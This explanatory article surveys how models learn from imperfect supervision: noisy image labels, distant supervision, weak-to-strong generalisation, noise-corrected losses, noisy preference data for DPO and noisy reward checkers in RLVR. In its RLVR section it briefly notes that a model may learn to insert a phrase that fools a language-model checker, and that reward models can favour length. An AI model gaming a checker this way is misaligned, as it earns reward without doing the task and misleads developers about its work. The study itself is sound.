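# Learning from imperfect supervision: noisy labels, proxy rewards and weak teachers in machine learning

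## The target, the teacher and the student

Learning from imperfect supervision is the part of machine learning that deals with training signals that are partly wrong. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs fit some signal, such as the labels people have attached to photographs. The simplest theory assumes that the signal is correct, but in practice annotators misread pictures, databases have gaps, and scoring rules capture only part of what their designers wanted. A model trained on such a signal may learn some or all of its mistakes. It may also become more accurate than the source it learned from, and this happens often enough that some methods depend on it.

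### Four cases

Researchers have long compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by category. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, then showed each flagged image to five paid workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers confirmed it, and found 2,916 wrong labels, just under 6% of the set. They also scored existing models against both the original and the corrected labels, using only images with a clear correction. Large models matched the original, wrong labels more often than small models did, and the corrected labels less often. The models had not trained on these images, so they cannot have memorised the individual errors. They had more likely learned a pattern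 from similar errors in their training images.

A database can supply labels in place of a human annotator. In *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) trained a model to recognise relations in text, such as the one between a person and a birthplace, without paying people to label sentences. They took the labels from Freebase, a database of several thousand relations. If Freebase lists two names under a relation, a sentence containing both names counts as an example of that relation. This method is called distant supervision. According to course slides from the University of Washington, the training set had 1.8 million instances of 102 relations. Some labels produced this way are wrong. If the database records that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, a sentence about Marie Curie giving a lecture in Warsaw is also labelled "born in".

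A model that writes summaries has no single correct output to copy. In the standard method, described in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), people compare several responses to the same request, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the writing model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the people making the comparisons were biased toward long summaries, the reward model will score longer summaries higher.

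Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small language model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model nearly always became more accurate than the smaller one. The researchers called this weak-to-strong generalisation.

One notation fits all four. The target f is what the student ought to learn, the signal g is what the teacher supplies, and the error e is the difference between them, so that g = f + e. For rewards the equation is literal, because all three are numbers. It is also literal for yes/no labels coded as 1 and 0, where e is +1 for a false yes, −1 for a missed yes and 0 otherwise. Labels with many categories can't be subtracted, so e just records where g differs from f and which category g gives instead.

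| Case | Target f | Teacher's signal g | Error e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | What the picture shows | The label on file | A tiger filed as a cheetah |
| Sentence | The relation that the sentence states | The relation that the database lists for the two names | A lecture in Warsaw labelled as a birth there |
| Summary | How good the summary is | The reward model's score | Points for length alone |
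| Large model | The correct answer | The small model's answer | The small model's mistakes |

The student trains on g, and its users care about f.

### How a model learns from a signal

The training loss measures how badly the student's outputs fit the signal on the training examples. For classification, the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training changes the parameters in many small steps, each of which should lower the average loss. The loss is calculated without the target f, so when a label is wrong, a student that predicts the right answer has a higher loss on that example than one that predicts the label.

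Generalisation means performance on examples outside the training set. A student that has only stored its training examples has a low training loss but generalises badly, a failure known as overfitting. Researchers therefore hold back a test set, and when the teacher is imperfect they can use it to measure both the student's agreement with g and its agreement with f. A student can score high on one and low on the other. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the weak-to-strong experiments with openly available models, points out that a student can reproduce its teacher's flaws on new examples, which differs from overfitting to individual data points.

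Large models usually train in two stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, it trains on a much smaller set of examples for one task. A pre-trained student therefore starts with abilities that the teacher never supplied, unlike a student that starts from random parameters. Burns and colleagues argue that a weak teacher only has to draw these abilities out.

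Reinforcement learning replaces the labelled example with a score. The model produces an output, a reward function returns a number, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Nobody has to write down a correct answer, and the model can arrive at outputs that no person would have thought to demonstrate. The usual measure of how far it has moved from its starting behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one, then for a given request

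KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. It is zero as long as the two models give the same probabilities. A model that now always produces an output to which the starting model gave one chance in a hundred has moved by log 100, or about 4.6. Developers often subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward to keep the model close to where it began. "Optimisation pressure" means how far training has pushed the model in search of reward, and KL divergence is the common way to put a number on it.

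### Random and systematic error

A teacher's errors are random when they are independent from one example to the next, given the true answers. They are systematic when they depend on features of the examples, so that the teacher gets similar examples wrong in the same way. Which kind of error a teacher makes cannot be determined from its accuracy alone.

Suppose two teachers sort animal photographs into dogs and other animals. The careless teacher mislabels a random 20% of the photographs. The wolf-blind teacher mislabels only wolves, which make up 20% of the photographs, and calls every one a dog. Both are 80% accurate. Among a thousand similar pictures of terriers, the careless teacher labels about 800 as dogs and about 200 as something else. A student that fits those labels gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 on every terrier, so it is right every time if it answers with the most probable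 label. The wolf-blind teacher labels wolves consistently, so the student learns to call them dogs, and more photographs labeled by this teacher reinforce the error.

If we test each student on new labels from its own teacher, the careless teacher's student agrees with 80% of them and the wolf-blind teacher's student with 100%. On the true labels, the careless teacher's student scores 100% and the wolf-blind teacher's student 80%. Anyone who had only the teachers' labels would therefore pick the less accurate student.

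The careless teacher's student does well only because it always gives its most probable answer. If it sampled answers in proportion to its own probabilities, it would mislabel one terrier in five, as its teacher did. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) generalize this. Assuming unlimited data and a student that can fit any distribution, they prove that a student that samples from its learned probabilities never scores above its best teacher. They then consider a teacher that answers at random with probability ρ and correctly otherwise. A student outperforms this teacher once its "temperature" is low enough. Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly a model concentrates on its most probable answer.

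Burns and colleagues tested the contrast on a set of science questions. Their teachers were simple classifiers that saw only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce every mistake. Students trained by these teachers were only slightly more accurate than the teachers themselves. The researchers then flipped some of the correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as the teachers. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. On language tasks, the researchers flipped the labels of the longest questions, again matching accuracy, and students learned to reproduce these errors much faster than the mistakes of a real small model.

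Statisticians divide errors more finely, by what the probability of an error depends on. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Biquality Learning* (Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues, 2020) describes three cases. The probability may be the same for all examples ("completely at random"), which takes a single number to describe. It may differ by true class ("at random"), which takes a short list of numbers, or vary with the example itself ("not at random"), which takes a whole function. Random error, in the sense used here, includes the first two cases, since a noise rate is the probability of an error given the true answer. Northcutt and colleagues call the errors in ImageNet mainly systematic, yet their algorithm assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, as when a tiger is more likely to be labelled a cheetah than a CD player. In the sense used here, that error is random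 if all tigers are equally likely to be mislabelled, and systematic if only tigers in tall grass are at risk.

Whether an error counts as random also depends on what information the student receives. If an annotator gets careless on Friday afternoons, the errors follow a rule, but a student that receives only the photos cannot detect it, so for that student the errors are noise. If the data also included when each photo was labeled, the student could learn the rule. This is why Burns and colleagues insist on judging a teacher's errors in relation to a particular student.

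### What it means to exceed the teacher

Claims that a student has outperformed its teacher rest on one of three comparisons, some much stricter than others.

The weakest claim is that the student beats its own teacher, which can be true by a small margin. When Burns and colleagues had small models teach large ones to predict human preferences between chatbot responses, the students beat their teachers but usually closed only about a tenth of the gap between their teachers' performance and what they could have achieved with correct labels.

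With several teachers, a student may beat the average teacher and still be worse than the best one. Zhang and colleagues use "transcendence" only for a student whose expected score is higher than that of every teacher. They trained chess models on human games by players below a chosen rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500 when they nearly always chose their most probable move. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its data.

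That connection is easier to examine when researchers control the errors. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a world of fictional facts and simulated experts who each know a fixed share of them. A language model trained on the writings of 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This worked because the experts' mistakes were independent and scattered over many wrong answers, so the correct answer was still the most common. When non-experts share a misconception, following the majority no longer helps. The paper describes two other ways the student can reach the right answer in such cases. Experts may write mostly about what they know, so the better-informed answers dominate on each topic, or the student may combine facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could answer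 alone.

The most demanding comparison is with the ceiling, the performance that the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. The ceiling depends on the student as well as the task, and a larger student generally has a higher one. Measuring it requires the correct labels that are assumed to be missing, so it is useful in experiments but seldom available in practice. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical analysis of weak-to-strong generalisation, adds a more practical comparison between the student and a copy of the same strong model trained directly on the few correct labels used to prepare the teacher. If the copy does better, using the weak teacher wasted computing time.

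### The performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues combine the teacher, the student and the ceiling in a single figure, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

with all three measured against correct answers. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%. The gap is 30 points, the student has covered 15 of them, and PGR is 0.5. A student that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. A perfect imitation of the teacher has a PGR of 0, though the converse does not hold, since a student can also swap some of the teacher's mistakes for an equal number of its own. The measure has stuck: *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses the same formula and the same three models.

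PGR is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that a student recovers, so a more accurate student can have a lower PGR if its ceiling is higher. In an experiment with images, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%, to teach two students built on modern models that had been pre-trained without labels. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of about 58%. The other was more accurate, at 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 41.5%. These accuracies were measured against the labels of the ImageNet validation set, nearly 6% of which Northcutt and colleagues had found to be wrong.

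PGR becomes unreliable when the teacher and ceiling have similar scores. A teacher at 89%, a student at 89.5% and a ceiling of 90% again give a PGR of 0.5. But on a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can easily move the student's score by a point, which would change its PGR to 1.5 or −0.5. With the 30-point gap of the earlier example, a one-point change would move PGR by only about 0.03. In EleutherAI's replication, the teacher, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 on four of the 25 datasets, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the group dropped those four from its other results. A few tasks with very small gaps can also largely determine an average PGR. Burns and colleagues report medians for their language tasks, which such outliers distort less, but the raw scores are still worth reading alongside any PGR.

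### Earlier attempts at a common account

Several researchers have tried to fit the different kinds of imperfect labels into one framework. Nodet and colleagues use three axes: labels can be inaccurate (wrong), inexact (attached to something close to what the task concerns, such as a whole image instead of the relevant part) or incomplete (missing for many examples). They class labels from hand-written rules or from another model as inexact, though they acknowledge that the boundaries between the categories are not sharp.

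*Unified Risk Analysis for Weakly Supervised Learning* (Chiang and Sugiyama, 2023) gives a single mathematical framework for fifteen settings. It treats imperfect labels as contamination, meaning that the available data are a mixture of the clean data one would want. For example, two piles of unlabelled examples might contain 80% and 30% positives. The average loss over each pile is a weighted average of the loss on positives and the loss on negatives, with known weights. Solving the two resulting equations gives the loss that correct labels would have produced. The shares of positives must be known or estimated, and the method fails if they are equal, because the piles then carry no information about the classes.

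In *A General Framework for Learning from Weak Supervision*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) cover eleven settings with a different method. They treat the true label as a hidden quantity and alternate between estimating it from the weak information and refitting the model. There is less theory for students that learn from other models. In *Learning from Weak Supervision*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, Lang (2025) argues that existing work on noisy labels and crowdsourcing misses key aspects of learning from other models, and that the reasons this learning succeeds remain poorly understood.

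These frameworks cover labels but not rewards under optimisation. Chiang and Sugiyama measure success only by classification risk, the expected loss on correctly labelled data. Even Burns and colleagues, who train reward models, stop before the reinforcement learning and measure only how accurately the student predicts people's preferences. A photograph stays the same however the student classifies it, but a model in reinforcement learning produces the outputs that the reward model scores. Training moves it towards outputs with a high g, and a high g can come from f or from e.

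## Random errors in labels

The careless teacher's student had hundreds of near-identical terriers to learn from, but most data are less repetitive. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) proved that a student can overcome random errors even if it never sees the same example twice, as long as it chooses among a limited number of rules.

### One noise rate for all labels

Their example is a customs official who is learning to recognise smugglers. The official searches every traveller, records who was smuggling, and looks for a rule that predicts this from appearance and behaviour. The record is occasionally wrong, because a search misses something or an innocent traveller is carrying someone else's contraband. In the mathematical version, a true rule labels every example, and the teacher reverses each label independently with probability η < 1/2. The student has N candidate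 rules, including the true one, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels.

Consider a candidate that differs from the true rule on a fraction d of all examples. It disagrees with a recorded label either because the rule is wrong and the label right, or because the rule is right and the label wrong:

disagreement = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The true rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a fraction η of the labels, and every other rule disagrees with more. At a noise rate of 30%, the true rule disagrees with 30% of the labels, while a rule that errs on 10% of examples disagrees with 34%. The true rule therefore fits the noisy labels best.

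Noise does make the rules harder to tell apart. A rule with error ε stands out from the true rule by a margin of only ε(1 − 2η), and the number of observations needed to detect a difference between two frequencies grows with one over the square of that difference. Angluin and Laird's argument leads to a sufficient sample size of

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²),

where δ is the accepted risk of ending up with a rule whose error exceeds ε. The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is about 2.8 at a noise rate of 20%, 25 at 40% and 2,500 at 49%. At 50% the labels carry no information, and no amount of data helps.

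The student doesn't need to know η in advance, because the smallest disagreement that any rule achieves is an estimate of it. But finding that rule can be hard. Angluin and Laird show that the search is NP-complete even for rules that just list required attributes, which means nobody knows an algorithm that solves all large cases in reasonable time. For some families of rules, they avoid the search by testing each component of a rule separately.

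All this depends on the errors being random. Angluin and Laird contrast their result with one by Kearns and Li, who let an adversary choose and label a fraction of the examples. If the adversary controls 5% of them, then for a very wide range of problems no algorithm can guarantee an error below 5%.

### Unequal flip rates

A doctor reading scans may overlook many tumours and rarely report one that isn't there. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, allow for this with two noise rates. Let ρ₊ be the probability that the teacher labels a true positive as negative, and ρ₋ the probability that it labels a true negative as positive. The true-positive rate is then 1 − ρ₊ and the false-positive rate is ρ₋. The difference between them is the informativeness of the signal, also known as Youden's index:

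J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋.

J is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for a teacher that says "positive" equally often whatever the truth. With equal noise rates it reduces to 1 − 2η, the factor in Angluin and Laird's margin. (J has a similar role for yes/no rewards in reinforcement learning.)

Suppose that, given its features, an example is truly positive with probability p. The probability q that its recorded label is positive is

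q = (1 − ρ₊)p + ρ₋(1 − p) = ρ₋ + Jp.

Suppose the teacher flips 40% of positives and 10% of negatives, so that J = 0.5 and q = 0.1 + 0.5p. A classifier trained on the recorded labels learns q and normally predicts positive when q is above 0.5, which happens only if p is above 0.8. An example with a 70% chance of being positive has q = 0.45, so the classifier predicts negative. The right cut-off is the value of q at p = 0.5, which is 0.35. Using this cut-off corrects every such decision without retraining the model.

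In this example, the label errors cause wrong decisions only in uncertain cases. When the features determine the true class, q is either 0.1 or 0.6, and a cut-off of 0.5 still separates the two. But if the teacher flips 60% of the positives, even examples that are certain to be positive have q = 0.4, so the uncorrected classifier never predicts "positive". J is still positive, at 0.3, and a cut-off of 0.25 restores the correct decisions. This correction works even if one error rate exceeds one half, as long as the two rates add up to less than one.

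Developers can also build the shift into training by weighting the two kinds of mistake differently. In the worked example, missing a recorded positive would get a weight of 0.65 and a false alarm 0.35. Practitioners had long used weighted losses, and Natarajan and colleagues proved that the right weights make such losses tolerant of label noise.

Their other method corrects the loss itself. Write ℓ(+) for the loss that a given prediction incurs if the label is positive, and ℓ(−) if it is negative. The aim is a pair of corrected losses, ℓ̃(+) and ℓ̃(−), whose average over the teacher's random flips equals the loss on the true label. This gives one equation for true positives and one for true negatives:

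(1 − ρ₊) ℓ̃(+) + ρ₊ ℓ̃(−) = ℓ(+)

ρ₋ ℓ̃(+) + (1 − ρ₋) ℓ̃(−) = ℓ(−)

The solution is

ℓ̃(+) = [(1 − ρ₋) ℓ(+) − ρ₊ ℓ(−)] / J

ℓ̃(−) = [(1 − ρ₊) ℓ(−) − ρ₋ ℓ(+)] / J.

With noise rates of 40% for positives and 10% for negatives, the corrected losses are ℓ̃(+) = 1.8ℓ(+) − 0.8ℓ(−) and ℓ̃(−) = 1.2ℓ(−) − 0.2ℓ(+). A true positive keeps its label 60% of the time, so its expected corrected loss is 0.6ℓ̃(+) + 0.4ℓ̃(−) = ℓ(+). The correction doesn't identify which labels are wrong, but over many examples the student's average corrected loss approaches the average loss it would have had on correct labels.

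### Where the correction fails

The correction increases the variance of the loss. Suppose a student gives a true positive a probability of 0.9. Its ordinary loss on the correct label is 0.11. The corrected loss is −1.65 if the recorded label is positive and 2.74 if it is negative. Weighted by how often each label is recorded, these average to 0.11, but they are so far apart that estimating the average accurately takes many more examples. In the error bound of Natarajan and colleagues, the part that depends on the student's flexibility grows as 1/J. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the number of examples needed grows as 1/J², as it did for Angluin and Laird.

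The experiments fit this. On an artificial two-dimensional dataset, accuracy fell only from 90.8% with clean labels to 88.5% when the researchers flipped 40% of the labels in each class. They also tested the corrected loss on six small benchmark datasets, five of them with between about 200 and 1,000 examples. At the same 40% noise rate, where J is 0.2, its accuracy on four of the six was within three percentage points of the accuracy from always predicting the more common class. The researchers describe the methods as tolerating moderate to high noise, but that is generous for high noise on datasets this small.

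A flexible student can also overfit the corrected loss. On an example labelled positive, the loss falls without limit as the student's confidence in "positive" grows. Among many similar examples, the penalty on those labelled negative outweighs this gain. A student that can fit every example separately avoids this penalty, so its average loss can drop far below zero while it learns the wrong labels. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that unbiased estimates of this kind often lead to high variance and severe overfitting. A common remedy is to stop the estimated loss from going below zero.

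Another option is to keep the ordinary loss and adjust the student's predictions for the noise. The student predicts p, the training program converts it to q = ρ₋ + Jp, and the ordinary loss compares q with the recorded label. That loss can't become negative. Chiang and Sugiyama call this the forward method and the unbiased correction the backward method.

Both methods need the noise rates. Angluin and Laird could estimate theirs because they assumed that the features determine the true class. Without that assumption, a group of similar examples with 60% positive labels might consist of clear positives with a 40% flip rate, or of ambiguous cases whose labels are all correct. The recorded labels look the same either way, so the student needs trusted labels or some further assumption. Natarajan and colleagues tried several rates and kept those with the best accuracy on held-out data. But the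 held-out labels were noisy too, and by their own analysis the uncorrected cut-off agrees best with noisy labels. When they deliberately supplied wrong rates, though, accuracy usually stayed close to its level with the right ones.

Errors that depend on the example can make the method choose the wrong rule. Angluin and Laird give a case with two kinds of example, a and b, both truly positive. Kind a makes up 10% of the data and has 60% of its labels wrong, and kind b makes up 90% and has 48% wrong. The true rule, which calls both positive, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that calls a negative and b positive disagrees with 47.2%, so the student prefers it. This happens even though fewer than half of all labels are wrong, and more data would not help, as with the wolf-blind teacher.

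### Deep networks and wrong labels

The sample-size formula gives no guarantee for large neural networks. A network that can fit any labelling of its m training examples can represent at least 2^m rules, so ln N is at least 0.69m and the formula requires more than m examples even without noise. Such a network can match every training label, including the wrong ones, so choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements no longer leads to the true rule.

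In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks can fit purely random labels. The same year, Arpit and colleagues found that networks trained on real data learn the regular patterns before they memorise the noise. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) summarises both results.

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) tracked correctly and wrongly labelled training examples separately. Early in training, the network predicted the true label for many of the wrongly labelled examples, but it later memorised their wrong labels. Correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient at first. Once the network fits them, their contribution shrinks and the wrongly labelled examples have more influence. To prevent this memorisation, the paper adds a term to the loss that keeps the network's predictions close to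 its early ones.

Other remedies rely on the same observation. The simplest is to stop training early, which in some models acts as a mathematical filter on the teacher's errors. Many methods instead keep the examples with a small loss, assuming that their labels are probably correct. *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls this principle a cornerstone of the field. Memorisation also need not ruin everything a network has learned. Earlier experiments cited in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) suggest that networks trained on noisy labels can form useful internal representations even when their predictions generalise poorly.

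Most of the early evidence came from labels that researchers had flipped artificially. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) used new human annotations for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images, and compared them with artificial errors that had the same class-to-class rates. Networks memorised the human errors more easily, and at equal noise levels the human labels were harder to learn from. The paper's explanation is that people tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous images. Those errors depend on the individual image, so class-to-class rates don't fully describe them.

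Studies of image classifiers often find that networks learn correct labels before wrong ones, but this order can reverse in other settings. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained small networks on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, with some of the answers wrong. The experiments used full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole dataset. Accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones, and the gap was larger when wrong labels were rarer. The paper attributes the reversal to a stronger training signal from each wrong label than from each correct one. In that setting, a method that keeps the examples with the smallest loss early in training would tend to select the mislabeled ones.

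### Noisy comparisons between responses

A person's choice between two responses from a language model is a yes/no label, and it can be wrong like any other. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, put the usual share of wrong preferences in real datasets at 20% to 40%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives 5% to 20% as typical. The difference matters in practice because the factor 1/J² is about 1.2 at a noise rate of 5% and 25 at 40%.

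Much of the recent work concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO measures how much training has raised the log-probability of each response relative to the starting model. The margin Δ is this increase for the preferred response minus the increase for the rejected one, multiplied by a constant. The loss is −log σ(Δ), where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If annotators reverse a fraction ε of the preferences, the loss of a variant called robust DPO (rDPO) is

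[(1 − ε) · loss(as recorded) − ε · loss(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

This is Natarajan and colleagues' unbiased correction with equal noise rates. Another variant, cDPO, uses label smoothing, which treats each recorded preference as only probably right. Smoothing lowers the model's confidence but doesn't cancel the errors.

Wang and colleagues propose a third loss, UDPO:

−log[(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)], with a = ε/(1 − ε).

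Apart from a constant, this loss is the negative logarithm of (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ), the probability of the recorded preference after accounting for flips, so it is a forward correction. Ordinary DPO gives the most weight to pairs where the model strongly disagrees with the label, and mislabelled pairs are often among them. With UDPO, that weight falls to zero as the disagreement grows.

To test the losses, Wang and colleagues reversed some of the preferences in one dialogue dataset and one summarisation dataset, which both already contained natural errors. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and used GPT-5 to compare its responses with those of the model before preference training. The table gives the trained model's win rates in per cent.

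| Method | Dialogue, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% | Summaries, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| cDPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

Both corrections help substantially, while smoothing barely helps. However, the backward correction barely helped when applied to separate reward models. With the same Llama model, it raised the average win rate only from 75.5% to 75.7%, while the forward correction reached 79.4%.

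Wang and colleagues treat the noise rate as a setting to tune, and prove that assuming too high a rate does no harm. Their proof relies on one response in each pair being certainly better. Suppose that 70% of people prefer the first response, nobody makes a mistake, and the developer assumes a noise rate of 40%. The highest agreement the model can then predict is 60%, so it treats the 70% preference as a certainty. It still picks the more popular response but overestimates how much better it is.

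Other experiments from 2026 are less favourable to using a single correction for all pairs. *CompassDPO* (2026) reversed up to 30% of a set of safety preferences and found that cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline in performance, but that both still got noticeably worse at the higher rates. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gave rDPO the exact flip rate, and rDPO's average score was 45.3, compared with 40.7 for DPO and 36.8 for cDPO.

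Several new methods therefore assess each pair separately. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the model's own margin to estimate whether a recorded preference is correct, reversed or a tie, then reinforces, reverses or neutralises it. The method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives each pair its own weight. Its win rate rose from 53.4% to 55.1% as the flip rate went from 10% to 30%, and at every flip rate judges preferred its model to one trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped data. Removing the artificial flips can't account for all of that advantage, so the weighting may also discount errors in the original preferences.

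A model's own margin is useful evidence only if the model has learned the correct pattern before it memorises the errors. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) instead use disagreements among annotators. Standard training treats a 3-to-2 vote like a unanimous one. Their method uses the pattern of these disagreements to estimate how often each annotator errs, infers the most likely true preference, and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. It can detect a careless annotator, but if most annotators favour longer answers, they will agree with one another and the method will rate them as reliable.

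## Random errors in rewards

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train many language models for mathematics and programming. In RLVR, an automatic checker scores the model's responses. It compares the final answer to a maths problem with an answer key, and it runs a set of tests on a program. A response that passes gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0.

Checkers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which over 38% of the responses rejected by a rule-based maths checker were correct. Such a checker might reject 12/36 when the answer key says 1/3. Language models used as checkers tend to accept too many wrong answers, and some accept one because it opens with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem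 step by step". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives error rates for both kinds of checker on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its informativeness J was about 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50.

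### The group-normalised update

The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and the training program turns each reward r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to its size.

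Suppose two of eight responses are correct. With a perfect checker, each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If the checker also accepts one wrong response, that response and the two correct ones all get +1.29. If it rejects one of the correct responses, the other's advantage rises to +2.65, while the rejected one gets −0.38 and becomes less probable. If it rejects both, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

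### Speed and end point

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens when such errors are random and training continues for a long time. Let w be the probability that the model answers a given question wrongly. As with labels, ρ₊ is the probability that the checker rejects a correct response and ρ₋ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A correct response earns 1 − ρ₊ on average and a wrong one ρ₋, so the difference is J. Normalisation divides this by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. The average advantage of a correct response therefore exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where

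σ = √(q(1 − q)), with q = 1 − ρ₊ − Jw.

Here q is the share of all responses that the checker accepts.

The model controls w through an internal parameter z, with w = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The average update to z is proportional to w(1 − w) times the difference in advantage. A small change in z in turn changes w by w(1 − w) times as much. Together these give

dw/dt = −c · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²,

where c is a positive constant that depends on the size of the training steps. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so J alone determines the direction. If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, it has no systematic tendency and only drifts by chance, and if J is below zero, wrong answers take over. Within the range of positive J, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate".

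They estimate that training takes about twice as many steps at J = 0.5 as with a perfect checker. Their equation implies a larger slowdown late in training. If a checker errs on 25% of correct and 25% of wrong responses, and the model starts out wrong half the time, getting wrong answers down to 1% takes about five times as many steps as with a perfect checker, and getting them down to 0.1% takes about 14 times as many. When a perfect checker scores a nearly perfect model, the rewards hardly vary, so σ is small and a rare mistake gets a very negative advantage. Random errors keep σ large, which makes the advantage for such a mistake less negative.

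To check the predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed the test results. The untrained model solved 12.8% of held-out problems on the first attempt. The table shows the results after training, averaged over five runs.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
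| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. Training stopped after 1,410 updates, when the noisier runs were still behind, so whether all runs reach the same end point remains untested.

At J = 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. Rad and colleagues relate this to the speed of learning late in training, but their formulas imply that learning at that stage should be faster with a checker that never rejects a correct program. The early stage of training fits the result better. When 87% of programs are wrong, a checker that accepts 70% of them produces rewards with a standard deviation of 0.44, while one that rejects 70% of the correct programs produces a standard deviation of 0.19. At the same J,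 the second checker therefore gives more than twice the difference in advantage between correct and wrong programs.

### What the model assumes

Training can help only if the model sometimes produces a correct response. If w is exactly 1, no response is correct and the equation gives no change. Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR can make a model use solutions it already finds occasionally, but cannot reliably add new ones. In practice, a problem that the model solves once in a million attempts is also too hard to learn from, because a group usually contains only eight or sixteen responses.

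The derivation assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. A checker that accepts any response containing a certain phrase violates this assumption, and the model may learn to use the phrase. The derivation also assumes small training steps, averages over the randomness of sampling, and ignores any effect that learning to answer one question has on the others.

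The shared end point disappears when developers add a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour. The share of wrong answers then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J weakens the pull of the reward, so more wrong answers remain however long training lasts. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by El Mansouri and colleagues with such a penalty and a fixed training length, in which independent random flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may be due to the lack of clipping in the experiment, which usually limits how much one update can change a response's probability.

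### Correcting the rewards

Cai and colleagues carry the two corrections for noisy labels over to rewards. The backward correction replaces the observed reward r with

(r − ρ₋) / J.

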